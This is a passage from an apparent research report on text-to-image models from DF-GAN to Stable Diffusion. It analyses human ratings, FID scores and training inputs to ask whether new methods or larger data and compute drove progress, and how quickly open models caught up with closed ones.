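DF-GAN became public in August 2020 and GLIDE in December 2021. Realism rose by 712 points in those 16 months, or by about 520 with the lower estimate for DALL-E's lead. That is 390 to 530 points a year. At that pace, each year's best model would beat the previous year's in 90% to 96% of comparisons.

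| Assumed earlier progress per year | Win rate against the previous year's best | How early GLIDE was |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | 3.9 to 5.8 years |
| 200 points | 76% | 1.3 to 2.2 years |
| 400 points | 91% | on schedule to 0.4 years |

Text-to-image GANs sometimes improved quickly. AttnGAN, for example, halved StackGAN's FID on COCO in eleven months. But they seem unlikely to have improved at 400 points a year for long, so the ratings favour a jump of at least a year or two. The table can't establish one without real ratings of the older GANs.

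DF-GAN was also no longer the best GAN when DALL-E appeared. XMC-GAN had just reached an FID less than half of DF-GAN's, but OpenAI's raters didn't compare it with DALL-E. If XMC-GAN's pictures were also much more realistic than DF-GAN's, GANs had already made part of the first gain.

Christiano's argument that neglected abilities can improve suddenly fits the first step, since caption match on open-ended prompts had received little investment before DALL-E. It fits GLIDE less well, because GLIDE improved caption match far less than realism, which researchers had been working on for years. A defender of his view could reply that GLIDE led mostly because DALL-E's pictures were blurry, and that GANs had made sharp ones long before.

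### Imagen against photographs and DALL-E 2

Saharia and colleagues showed raters a COCO photograph next to a picture that Imagen had made from the photograph's caption, and asked which looked more real. The test used 200 captions, and the researchers kept only the ratings of people who answered at least 80% of the control questions correctly.

Raters chose Imagen's picture over a photograph about 39% of the time. The rate rose to about 44% without captions that mentioned people, so people were still a weakness. In Elo points, Imagen was about 75 behind the photographs overall and about 43 behind without those captions.

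That left little room for improvement on this test. GLIDE's lead over DALL-E was more than four times the gap between Imagen and real photographs. However, the images were only 256 by 256 pixels, and many faults that are obvious at full size are hard to see at that resolution.

For caption match, other raters saw one picture at a time and said whether the caption described it accurately. "Yes" counted as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. Imagen averaged 91.4 and the photographs 91.9, a difference within the margin of error.

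Google designed DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts, to leave more room for improvement. For each prompt, raters saw eight randomly chosen pictures from Imagen and eight from a rival. They said which set was of higher quality and which matched the caption better, or that they had no preference. Google used 275 raters, 25 for each of the 11 prompt categories.

Raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 by a clear margin on both questions, and also to GLIDE, VQGAN-CLIP and an early latent diffusion model. Saharia and colleagues present the overall rates as a bar chart, so converting them to Elo points would give false precision. Of these ratings, this result is still the best evidence of a substantial gain in spring 2022. A test on COCO captions alone could have missed most of that gain.

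Google chose the prompts and ran the test, which might have favoured Imagen. DrawBench tests colours, counting and lettering, and DALL-E 2 was known to have trouble with two of these. But Google took some of the prompts from OpenAI's own DALL-E paper, from outside critics and from Reddit, and it didn't select Imagen's best pictures. The choice of prompts seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

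### Old and new models in the same test

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani, Togashi and colleagues warn against comparing preference tests over time, because a model can win simply by facing a weak opponent. They instead asked people to rate each picture separately on two five-point scales: realism, from 1 (AI-generated photo) to 5 (real photo), and caption match, from 1 (no match) to 5 (exact match). Three people rated each picture, and the COCO test used 1,000 captions.

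| Model | First public | Realism, COCO | Match, COCO | Realism, DrawBench | Match, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE (GAN) | November 2021 | 1.77 | 3.73 | 1.82 | 3.35 |
| GLIDE, small public version | December 2021 | 2.56 | 2.96 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| CogView2 (autoregressive) | April 2022 | 2.19 | 3.55 | 2.27 | 3.29 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | August 2022 | 3.09 | 4.35 | 2.87 | 3.99 |
| Real photographs | | 4.49 | 4.78 | | |

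Stable Diffusion closed about half the gap in realism between LAFITE and photographs, and about 60% of the gap in caption match. LAFITE was only nine months older. On a third set of prompts, from Google's Parti project, Stable Diffusion again scored highest on both scales.

The other models' rankings follow their release order less closely. Raters found GLIDE's pictures more realistic than CogView2's, although GLIDE was four months older. GLIDE probably scored low for matching COCO captions because OpenAI had removed pictures of people from the public version's training data, and many COCO captions mention people. On DrawBench, the three older models did not differ significantly in caption match.

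These results seem to date the jump to August 2022, much later than OpenAI's tests do. The dates differ largely because Otani and colleagues could test only models that outsiders could run, and the public GLIDE had far fewer parameters than the 3.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI compared with DALL-E. A test of public models therefore shows when good models became available, which can be many months after a laboratory first built one.

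*Probing Commonsense Reasoning Capability of Text-to-Image Generative Models via Non-visual Description* (2023) shows a similar pattern, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a photo of a named object, minDALL-E, a public replication of DALL-E, scored 0.92 out of 1 in the human evaluation, GLIDE 0.84 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 1. When the prompt described the object indirectly, they scored 0.09, 0.19 and 0.47. From minDALL-E to Stable Diffusion 1.5, scores rose about fivefold on the indirect prompts but only slightly on the simple ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later version, did slightly worse than 1.5 on both kinds of prompt.

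### How much the raters matter

The choice of raters can change a score more than a new model does. In a pilot study, Otani and colleagues showed the same 100 Stable Diffusion pictures to groups of online workers with different qualifications. A loosely screened group gave them 3.81 for realism, while a group with Amazon's "Master" qualification gave them 2.65. The difference is more than twice the gap between GLIDE and Stable Diffusion in the COCO test.

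The loosely screened workers also agreed with each other much less. Their agreement on realism was 0.11, against 0.53 for the Masters, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Clearer question wording also helped. Scores from separate studies are therefore hard to compare, even if the studies all use a five-point scale.

Raters agreed poorly on DrawBench, at 0.13 for realism and 0.19 for caption match, compared with 0.41 and 0.48 on COCO. They have trouble judging a picture when the prompt is long, misspelt or nearly impossible. The same difficulty affects Google's comparison of Imagen and DALL-E 2, although averaging over many raters makes the overall preference more reliable than any single judgement.

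Most published tests gave too little detail for anyone to check for such problems. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 text-to-image papers and found that only 20 included human ratings. Four of those 20 disclosed how many people rated each sample, and none reported how well the raters agreed. The same study found that with 100 or fewer prompts, the ranking of the four models it tested could change by chance.

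Their results are further evidence against the automatic scores. FID ranked CogView2 first, but people ranked it third for realism. LAFITE had the highest CLIP score, above even the real photographs, which the researchers suspect is because it used CLIP in training.

### Automatic substitutes for raters

A few later benchmarks score old and new models together without a new group of raters each time. The Human Preference Score, or HPS, comes from a version of CLIP trained further on people's choices between pictures. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), a survey, gives the formula as

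HPS = 100 cos(v, t)

where v and t are the lists of numbers for the picture and the prompt, as in CLIP. The first version learned from choices made on the chat service Discord, whose users strongly favoured certain styles. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) used contract workers instead and a much larger dataset, with 798,000 choices. Its benchmark covers models from LAFITE and GLIDE to DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

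HPS is useful for comparing pictures but less useful for finding out what improved in 2021, because it combines realism, caption match and general attractiveness in one number. A gain in one can hide a loss in another.

*TIFA* (2023) measures prompt fidelity more directly, by checking a picture with questions derived from its prompt. For "a red cube on a blue cube", one question might be what colour the upper cube is. It tests models ranging from AttnGAN (2017) to Stable Diffusion 2.1, so it covers both the GANs and their successors. However, a question-answering model answers the questions, and its mistakes affect the score.

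*DALL-Eval* (2022) combined automatic scoring with human ratings. It used a captioning model to describe each picture and checked whether the description recovered the original prompt. Five people also rated how well each of 200 pictures matched its caption, on a five-point scale. Using both methods can reveal where automatic scores and human judgement disagree.

### What the models of 2022 still got wrong

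High average ratings hid several weaknesses. One was in attribute binding, which means giving each property to the right object. DALL-E had trouble with this from the start. When the prompt asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals or drew the hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog.

DALL-E 2 was a step backwards on this problem. Ramesh and colleagues found it worse than GLIDE at drawing a red cube on top of a blue one. When they gave the decoder the CLIP embedding of a real picture, it often swapped the colours of two objects and didn't reliably reproduce their relative sizes. The likely cause is that CLIP is poor at recording which property belongs to which object. This may also explain why DALL-E 2 lost slightly to GLIDE on caption match.

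Spelling was another common failure. Given a prompt for a sign that says "deep learning", DALL-E 2 produced jumbled letters. CLIP's embedding may not record exact spelling, and the text encoder makes the problem worse because it splits captions into tokens that can stand for whole words or parts of words. The model never receives individual letters, so it has to learn how each token looks in writing from pictures that contain it.

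Counting remained difficult as well. For *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (2022), twenty students gave 3,600 ratings to pictures from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 scored 65.7% on counting and Stable Diffusion 54.4%. Both scored about 57% on shapes but did much better on faces, where DALL-E 2 scored 81.7% and Stable Diffusion 70.2%. Scores mostly fell as prompts became harder.

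Models also struggled with things that seldom or never appear in their training pictures. GLIDE failed to draw a cat with eight legs, a car with triangular wheels or a mouse hunting a lion.

Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson looked for such weaknesses in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), and Google made their prompts one of DrawBench's categories. One prompt asks for a pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring, which requires the right object, number and layout. Another asks for someone paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter. A model that responds to "pizza" and "quarter" but not to how the words relate will draw an ordinary pizza and an ordinary coin. These prompts test a different ability from COCO's captions, which a picture with the right objects usually matches well.

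Later models reduced these failures. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3, released in 2023, to follow prompts more closely by using long descriptive captions written by another model. In *DEsignBench* (2023), raters preferred DALL-E 3 to Midjourney and SDXL in all eight categories of design tasks. By 2025, developers were advertising accurate lettering as a strength of their models, including ChatGPT's image generator and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. Leading models of 2025 and 2026 handle short text on signs and simple colour assignments far better than DALL-E 2 did, but exact counts and crowded layouts remain harder.

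## Did larger inputs or new methods cause the gain?

New methods account for most of the measured gain in realism during 2021, while far larger datasets let models attempt almost any prompt. Developers could have improved image generators by training the same methods on more pictures with more computing power, or by finding methods that make better pictures from the same resources. Several laboratories published tests that change one of these factors and hold the other roughly constant, which allows a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

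### What went into each model

Text-to-image GANs learned from small datasets. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists 12,000 training pairs for the usual set of bird photographs, 82,000 for COCO and 507,000 for the largest set. DALL-E learned from 250 million captioned images, about 3,000 times the number in COCO's training set.

The table combines Kang and colleagues' figures with others from the developers' papers. "Training examples" counts every image processed during training, including repeats, totaled across all the networks in a system. A chip day is one day's work by one Nvidia A100 or one Google TPU v4, which have similar peak speeds.

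| First public | Model | Image-text pairs | Parameters | Training examples | Chip days | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | XMC-GAN | 82,000 | about 0.17 billion | | | 9.33 (trained on COCO) |
| January 2021 | DALL-E | 250 million | 12.0 billion | 1.5 billion | | about 28 |
| December 2021 | GLIDE | 250 million | 5.0 billion | 5.9 billion | roughly DALL-E's computation | 12.24 |
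| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 250 million for the image networks | 5.5 billion | 5.6 billion | | 10.39 |
| May 2022 | Imagen | 860 million | 3.0 billion, plus 4.6 billion in the text encoder | 15.4 billion | 4,755 | 7.27 |
| June 2022 | Parti | over 4 billion | 20.0 billion | 3.7 billion | at least 17,000 (estimated below) | 7.23 |
| October 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | up to 2 billion | 0.9 billion | 3.2 billion | 6,250 | 9.62 |
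| March 2023 | GigaGAN | up to 2.7 billion | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion | 4,783 | 9.09 |

Most of the growth in data came between the COCO-trained GANs and DALL-E, which was trained on thousands of times more data. Imagen's dataset was only 3.4 times as large as DALL-E's. Yet DALL-E's FID was no better than that of the GANs it was compared with, so the extra data didn't by itself improve this score.

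Model size explains even less of the gain. DALL-E has more parameters than any other system in the table except Parti, but it has the worst score. The image generators became smaller from DALL-E to GLIDE to Imagen, and the scores improved.

GLIDE and Imagen are more closely matched than the table suggests, because Imagen's 15.4 billion examples are the total for three networks. Its base network, which draws the first 64-pixel picture, trained for 2.5 million steps on 2,048 images per step, or 5.1 billion examples. GLIDE's base network trained for the same number of steps with the same number of images per step. But GLIDE's examples came from 250 million pairs, so each pair was used about 20 times, compared with about six times for each of Imagen's pairs.

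Kang and colleagues list about 320 TPU days for Parti, which can't be right for the version with 20 billion parameters. Training a network of this kind takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Parti turns every image into 1,024 tokens, so its 3.7 billion examples contain 3.8 trillion tokens, which would require about 4.5 × 10²³ operations. The true number is closer to 4 × 10²³, because part of the network processes only the caption, which is much shorter. A TPU v4 can perform at most 275 trillion operations per second, so one chip would have needed about 17,000 days at full speed, and longer in practice.

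Developers also began using much more computation to generate each image. LAFITE, a GAN, takes 0.02 seconds per image, while GLIDE, a diffusion model, takes 15 seconds. Some of the improvement over GANs therefore required extra computation that training figures don't include.

### GLIDE against DALL-E

GLIDE used the same training data as DALL-E and roughly the same amount of training computation. Its base model was smaller, with 3.5 billion parameters compared with DALL-E's 12 billion, but human raters clearly preferred its pictures. Larger inputs can't explain that result, so it must have come from new methods.

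It is less clear which methods caused the gain, because GLIDE differed from DALL-E in several ways. It used diffusion and guidance, and its pictures didn't pass through the network that removed fine detail from DALL-E's. Nichol and colleagues measured the effect of guidance separately, so it is possible to estimate how GLIDE would have done without it.

The table shows GLIDE's lead over DALL-E in Elo points, without CLIP selecting images, minus the gain from guidance in two tests that compared GLIDE with and without it.

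| Quality | GLIDE's lead | Worth of guidance | Lead without guidance | Preference rate without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 288 | 157 to 171 | 117 to 131 | 66% to 68% |
| Caption match | 241 | 168 to 217 | 24 to 73 | 53% to 60% |

Guidance therefore accounts for more than half of the lead on realism and at least two thirds of the lead on caption match. The calculation assumes that Elo points from separate tests can be added, and such sums were off by 40 or 50 points in earlier checks. An unguided GLIDE might have had no lead on caption match.

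Guidance also works without diffusion, however. Meta applied it to the choice of tokens in its autoregressive model Make-A-Scene in March 2022, and Google did the same in Parti. Autoregressive models can also produce sharper detail if a better compression network preserves more of it. GLIDE's win is strong evidence that new methods improved results, but much weaker evidence that the field needed diffusion in particular.

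### Guidance or a larger network?

Nichol and colleagues asked whether training such a large model was worthwhile. They trained a second version of GLIDE, with 300 million parameters, on the full dataset and had people compare both sizes, with and without guidance. The scores are in Elo points, and only the differences between them are meaningful.

| Parameters | Guidance scale | Realism | Caption match |
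|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 1.0 (no guidance) | −131.8 | −136.4 |
| 300 million | 4.0 | 28.2 | 70.9 |
| 3.5 billion | 1.0 (no guidance) | −23.9 | −27.1 |
| 3.5 billion | 3.0 | 133.0 | 140.5 |

Guidance raised the small model's realism score by 160 points and the large model's by 157. Making the model nearly twelve times as large raised the score by 108 points without guidance and 105 with it. An advantage of 160 points corresponds to a preference rate of about 72%, and 105 points to about 65%. The small model with guidance scored higher than the large one without it, by 52 points on realism and 98 on caption match.

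If each doubling in size adds the same number of points, the larger network gained about 30 points per doubling. Guidance would then add as many points as more than five doublings, which would make the model about 40 times as large. This extrapolates a long way from only two sizes, but it gives some idea of how much developers gained from a change that needs only a short extra round of training.

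Some of the 105-point gap probably comes from longer training rather than size, because the small model seems to have trained for 1.1 million steps before the final adjustments, compared with 2.5 million for the large one.

The table also overstates the value of guidance, because it compares guidance with plain sampling, which is a weak baseline. In 2021, developers had other ways to discard poor pictures. OpenAI used CLIP to choose the best of many DALL-E samples, which cut GLIDE's lead on caption match by about 100 points.

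More data helped in ways that these scores don't capture. OpenAI's public version of GLIDE had the same size and training settings as the 300-million-parameter model in the table, but was trained on a smaller, filtered dataset. In Nichol and colleagues' sample pictures, the models trained on the full dataset were much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The public version also drew worse recycling symbols, although the filter hadn't targeted them. The 300-million-parameter model trained on the full dataset could draw unusual combinations but often gave a property to the wrong object, and the large model did this less. These are a few examples rather than measurements, but they suggest that more data widened the range of things a model could draw, while a larger model was better at matching properties to objects.

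### Imagen's text encoder

Imagen's FID was 41% lower than GLIDE's, although its base network had slightly fewer parameters for generating images (2.0 billion against 2.3 billion) and processed the same number of examples during training, counting repeats. The improvement must have come from something else, and the main candidates are Imagen's larger dataset, text encoder and better sampling.

Saharia and colleagues compared text encoders by training small diffusion models of 300 million parameters, each with a different frozen encoder. They tried two sizes of BERT, an older language model, five sizes of T5 and one version of CLIP. BERT had been trained on about 20 gigabytes of text and T5 on about 800. Larger T5 encoders produced more realistic pictures that fit their captions better.

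Saharia and colleagues also varied the image network from 300 million to 2 billion parameters, training each size for 400,000 steps. Larger networks did better, but the gain was smaller than the gain from larger text encoders. They report both gains as curves of FID and CLIP score across many guidance scales, so the ratio between the two is hard to state. The comparison also favours the text encoder, because the size difference between the smallest and largest T5 is much greater than the sevenfold increase in the image network.

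The T5-XXL and CLIP text encoders had about the same FID and CLIP scores on COCO's captions, so the evidence for T5-XXL comes from DrawBench. Models with 300 million parameters did too poorly on DrawBench for a useful comparison, so Saharia and colleagues trained new ones with 1 billion. Raters preferred the T5-XXL model's images for caption match in all 11 categories.

A better text encoder helped on hard prompts, but the benefit was measurable only when the image network was large enough. Saharia and colleagues conclude that language models encode complicated sentences better than CLIP does. But T5-XXL, the language model they tested, is also far larger than CLIP's text encoder, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the encoder's type from the effect of its size.

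T5-XXL is hard to classify as an input or a method. Using a ready-made language model was a new idea for a diffusion system of this size, and it required almost no extra compute from the Imagen team. But T5-XXL came from an earlier, very large training run, which is not counted in Imagen's 4,755 chip days. GigaGAN and Stable Diffusion also rely on CLIP networks that others had already trained.

Some of Imagen's better FID came from sampling. When Saharia and colleagues applied guidance to the network that enlarges pictures from 64 to 256 pixels, FID kept improving until the guidance scale reached 7 to 10, and they used 8 for the published COCO score. OpenAI had prepared only GLIDE's base model for guidance. Imagen's enlarging network also had a more efficient layout and trained two to three times as fast per step as the earlier design. Neither the guidance nor the new layout required more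 data.

### Parti and the effect of size

Google's Parti shows the effect of model size when the method stays the same. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained four sizes of the model on the same data. All four used the same network to turn images into tokens and the same model to choose the best of 16 pictures for each prompt.

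| Parameters | Zero-shot COCO FID | Fall per doubling in size |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 | |
| 750 million | 10.71 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 8.10 | 13% |
| 20 billion | 7.23 | 4% |

Size clearly mattered, since the largest version had about half the FID of the smallest. But each doubling in size lowered FID by less than the one before. The last increase, from 3 to 20 billion parameters, added most of the compute but lowered FID by only 11%.

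Raters saw a larger difference between these two versions than one would expect from their FID scores. On PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 prompts that Yu and colleagues wrote or collected, a majority of five raters judged the larger model's picture more realistic in 56.8% of cases and a better match to the caption in 62.7%. Its advantage was greatest on lettering, unusual viewpoints and imaginary scenes, and the two were about equal on fruit, vegetables and plants. Only the largest model put the right words on a sign or drew a Porsche 356 that looked like the real car. The 3-billion-parameter version drew a convincing sports car, but not one that exists.

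The smallest Parti is even more informative than the largest, because it achieved an FID of 14.10, half of DALL-E's, with a much smaller model. It had 350 million parameters, and the whole system, including the separate network that turns its tokens back into pixels, was about a twelfth the size of DALL-E. Both models are autoregressive, so this improvement needed neither diffusion nor a larger network. It came from some mixture of guidance, a better compression network and more data, but the published results don't separate their effects.

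The largest Parti model matched Imagen's FID without diffusion, but by the estimate above, its training took at least three and a half times as many chip days as Imagen's, not counting the training of Imagen's text encoder. Diffusion may have improved on autoregressive models more by reducing the compute needed than by raising the best achievable image quality.

Yu and colleagues also tested how well a huge dataset does without a generator. For each prompt, they searched Parti's training data, about 4 billion images, for the best match and had raters compare it with Parti's picture. On COCO's everyday captions, raters preferred the retrieved photograph 54.8% of the time for realism but only 44.8% for caption match. On PartiPrompts, Parti won 63.2% of comparisons on realism and 75.9% on caption match, because the training data had no suitable picture for many of these prompts. A large enough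 collection is therefore almost sufficient for ordinary requests, but drawing a new scene requires a model that can combine what it has learned.

### GANs with web-scale data

If more data had caused most of the gain, an older GAN trained on web-scale data should have improved a great deal. Kang and colleagues tested this by giving StyleGAN2 text input and training it on captioned web images at 64 by 64 pixels. They then enlarged the model and added new components one at a time. Their FIDs come from 10,000 images, so they aren't comparable with the COCO scores above.

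| Version | Parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with text input | 28 million | 29.91 |
| The same design, larger | 159 million | 34.07 |
| With all the new components | 164 million | 13.67 |
| Larger again, with much longer training | 653 million | 9.18 |

Enlarging the old design made its FID worse. Adding the new components at almost the same size cut the FID by 60%. A larger network and longer training helped only after that change, lowering the FID by another third. The data and the number of training steps stayed the same in the first three rows, so this is the clearest evidence that more resources weren't enough for GANs.

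Several of the new components came from diffusion models. Kang and colleagues added attention within the picture and from the picture to the caption's words. The usual form of attention often made GAN training collapse, apparently because it lets small changes in the input change the output abruptly. They therefore measured similarity by the distance between two lists of numbers instead of their product, since the distance changes more gradually. They also gave the generator a bank of filters to mix differently for each prompt and, as in DF-GAN, trained the discriminator to reject pictures paired with the wrong caption.

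Rewarding pictures that CLIP matched to the right caption lowered the FID from 19.18 to 14.88, one of the largest single gains. As with T5-XXL in Imagen, this added knowledge from a network that others had trained on a separate large dataset.

The full-size GigaGAN had 1 billion parameters, 36 times as many as StyleGAN2. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a fairly close match in parameters and training compute. GigaGAN's FID on COCO was 9.09 and Stable Diffusion's was 9.62, practically a tie given how much FID varies with how it is measured. GigaGAN took 0.13 seconds to make a 512-pixel image, compared with 2.9 seconds for Stable Diffusion.

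But the tie in FID doesn't mean the pictures were equally good. Kang and colleagues write that GigaGAN's quality "is not yet comparable to production-grade models like DALL·E 2", even though DALL-E 2 had a worse FID (10.39). On prompts from the DALL-E 2 paper, such as a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, GigaGAN's pictures were less realistic and followed the text less well. GigaGAN also used about two and a half times as many chip days per training example as Stable Diffusion, although training examples aren't strictly equivalent across systems with such different parts.

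GigaGAN did much better at enlarging pictures. When enlarging ImageNet images from 64 to 256 pixels, its upsampler reached an FID of 1.2 in a single pass, while SR3, Google's diffusion upsampler, reached 5.2 with 100 steps. GANs had always been good at detail but weak at generating the contents of open-ended scenes, which an upsampler gets from its input image.

Sauer, Karras and colleagues (2023) also tried to revive GANs at the same time. In *StyleGAN-T*, they reported better results than earlier GANs and than diffusion models compressed to run in a few steps, but they still placed GANs "far behind the state-of-the-art" in large-scale text-to-image generation. They said a competitive GAN needed, among other things, more capacity, stable training on varied data, a closer fit to the text, and a way to trade variety for that fit, which diffusion models already had in guidance.

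Both GAN papers appeared in early 2023, two years after DALL-E. GANs could use web-scale data only after researchers had redesigned them, and by then most of the money and attention had moved elsewhere. Some of diffusion's lead in 2022 may therefore reflect where researchers put their effort rather than a limit of GANs themselves.

### The same score from less training

Methods that reach a given score with less data or computation are further evidence that larger inputs did not cause the whole gain. The early text-to-image version of latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, scored 12.63 on COCO after 0.27 billion training examples. GLIDE scored 12.24 after 5.9 billion examples, 22 times as many, and had more than three times as many parameters. The number of examples is only a rough guide to computation, because the two systems process pictures at different sizes. Still, a gap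 this large suggests that denoising compressed images made training much more efficient.

*An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this with a more direct comparison, finding that large diffusion models learn substantially more slowly when trained directly on pixels than when trained on compressed images. Both kinds of model use diffusion, so the difference comes from how they represent a picture.

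Muse, the Google model that refines a picture in repeated passes, needed about a seventh as many training examples as Parti to reach a similar FID. With 3 billion parameters each, Muse scored 7.88 after 0.5 billion examples and Parti scored 8.10 after 3.7 billion. The two models appeared about half a year apart and used different data and text encoders, so Muse's method of generating images can't explain the whole difference.

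Claims of cheap training may leave out earlier training. PixArt-α, a small diffusion transformer from 2023, started from a network that had already trained for 7 million steps on ImageNet. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that PixArt-α's developers found that models without this pretraining tended to draw distorted images. A fair account of PixArt-α's cost would include those steps.

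The same paper compares PixArt-α's design with the U-Net from Stable Diffusion 2, using TIFA, the test that checks a picture through questions about it. After equal numbers of training steps, the U-Net scored 0.80 and a PixArt-α variant with 0.9 billion parameters scored 0.78. A version with 3 billion parameters also scored below the U-Net. In this test, switching to the U-Net helped more than tripling the size of PixArt-α's network did. However, comparing models after equal numbers of steps favours designs that learn quickly, and transformers have since replaced the U-Net in many leading models.

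Training settings can also affect results. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes a way to find a good learning rate on small models and then use it for a large one. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the network. With a learning rate chosen this way, PixArt-α's architecture gave better results than the original model after the same 30 passes through the data. The search used 5.5% as much computation as one full training run. Developers could have made such an improvement at any time without new data or a larger model, and it would have looked like progress on a chart of scores.

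### How much can each explanation claim?

Judging by zero-shot COCO FID, new methods account for most of the gain in realism from DALL-E to Imagen. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the fall in FID came between DALL-E and GLIDE, which used the same data and roughly the same computation. The other 40% came between GLIDE and Imagen, whose base networks were about equal in size and training. Imagen's more varied data and pretrained text encoder may explain much of that 40%, but better sampling explains some of it too, so larger inputs account for less than 40% of the total improvement.

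That percentage depends on FID, which is a poor guide to how large a gain looks to people. Parti's FID of 7.23 was about two points better than XMC-GAN's 9.33. Yet on COCO captions, a majority of raters preferred Parti's picture in 91.7% of cases for realism and 90.5% for caption match, even though XMC-GAN had trained on COCO and Parti hadn't. An estimate that started from XMC-GAN and used human ratings might give data and model size a larger share of the gain, because Parti had far more of both.

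Larger inputs are a much better explanation for the wider range of prompts that models could handle. A GAN trained on 82,000 everyday photographs probably could not have learned to draw a hedgehog using a calculator, even with a different method. DALL-E could attempt such prompts in January 2021, before guidance and without diffusion, because OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

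The gain of spring 2022 had more mixed causes. Imagen's advantage on hard prompts owes a lot to a very large language model, and Parti's 20-billion-parameter version improved most over the smaller versions on lettering and imaginary scenes. Gwern and Scott Alexander, who expected further scaling to fix DALL-E 2's weaknesses, were therefore at least partly right. Scaling explains the step from DALL-E to GLIDE much less well.

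The two shares can't be exact, even in principle, because the value of each change depends on what is already in place. In GLIDE's ratings for caption match, the large guided model scored 277 points higher than the small unguided one. If guidance is added first, it adds 207 points and the larger network adds 70, so guidance gets 75% of the credit. If the larger network comes first, which is equally valid, it adds 109 points and guidance adds 168, so guidance gets 61%. For realism, guidance gets about 60% in either order.

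The dependence was far stronger in the move away from GANs. Training remained stable when OpenAI widened its ImageNet diffusion network to 2.3 billion parameters for GLIDE, but StyleGAN2's pictures got worse when Kang and colleagues enlarged it less than sixfold. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), a review of the field, describes the diffusion objective as "more stable and scalable than adversarial training", which fits both results. A laboratory limited to the GAN designs of 2019 could have gained little from 250 million captioned pictures. With diffusion and guidance, it would have had a very good generator of everyday scenes even if it trained only on COCO.

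## How quickly did open models match the closed ones?

Anyone with a suitable graphics card could run a fairly good alternative to DALL-E 2 within 138 days of OpenAI's announcement. Open copies of the designs behind DALL-E 2 and Imagen took about eight and eleven months, respectively. If published methods and large datasets explain most of the gain of 2021 and 2022, other developers with access to both should have been able to reproduce it. These lags are therefore a test of that explanation.

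An open model can match a closed one in three ways. It can be usable, meaning anyone can run it and get decent pictures from open-ended prompts. It can reach the same measured quality on the same test. Or it can reproduce the closed model's design, with the same kinds of network used for the same jobs. These can happen far apart in time and in any order.

| Closed system | Usable open model | Equal FID on COCO | Copy of the design |
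|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E, 5 January 2021 | Generators steered by CLIP, within months | CogView, May 2021, under 5 months | DALL-E mini, July 2021, about 6 months (much smaller) |
| DALL-E 2, 6 April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022, 138 days | Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022, about 6 months | Karlo, 1 December 2022, 239 days |
| Imagen, 23 May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022, 91 days | DeepFloyd IF, 28 April 2023, 340 days | DeepFloyd IF, 28 April 2023, 340 days |

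Most of these lags run from the day a company announced its system to the day outsiders could download the open model. The lag for CogView ends on the date of its paper, though the weights may have been released later. The lags for equal FID are upper limits, because an earlier open model may have reached the same score without anyone reporting it.

### Open projects before 2022

The first open alternatives to DALL-E needed no new training. Katherine Crowson's VQGAN+CLIP notebooks combined CLIP with VQGAN, a public network that turns a grid of codes into a picture. The program starts with random codes and repeatedly makes small changes to raise CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the prompt. VQGAN came from Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Björn Ommer, who later worked on latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion.

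Crowson also guided diffusion models with the public CLIP model, but Nichol and colleagues suspected that the results were worse because CLIP had not been trained on noisy images. Users compensated with tricks such as having CLIP score several altered copies of each picture.

CogView, an autoregressive model from China, came much closer to DALL-E's design. It had 4 billion parameters, a third as many as DALL-E, and took prompts in Chinese. Its FID of 27.1 was practically the same as DALL-E's, though both scores were measured on selected pictures, about one in 60 for CogView and one in 512 for DALL-E. CogView appeared less than five months after DALL-E, so it was probably a parallel project, started before OpenAI presented DALL-E, rather than a copy. In November 2021 the Russian bank Sber followed with ruDALL-E, a model for Russian prompts, and published the weights of a version with 1.3 billion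 parameters.

By then, outsiders had roughly matched DALL-E on the usual benchmark, but OpenAI moved ahead again in December with GLIDE. Nichol and colleagues warned that the full model would make convincing disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce. They therefore never released it, only a small diffusion model and a version of CLIP for guiding it, both trained on filtered data.

### From latent diffusion to Stable Diffusion

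In April 2022, the month DALL-E 2 was announced, Rombach and colleagues published the weights of a 1.45-billion-parameter latent diffusion model that generated images from text. They had trained it on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. People could also try the model in a web demo.

On COCO, the model's FID was 23.31 without guidance, better than DALL-E's, and 12.63 with guidance, practically the same as GLIDE's 12.24. The guided score appears to have been added after the paper's first version in December 2021, because Rombach and colleagues list it beside a score for Make-A-Scene, which Meta presented in March 2022. On this measure, an open model caught up with GLIDE in about four months. But the open model was designed for 256 by 256 pixel images, and larger ones worked only for some prompts.

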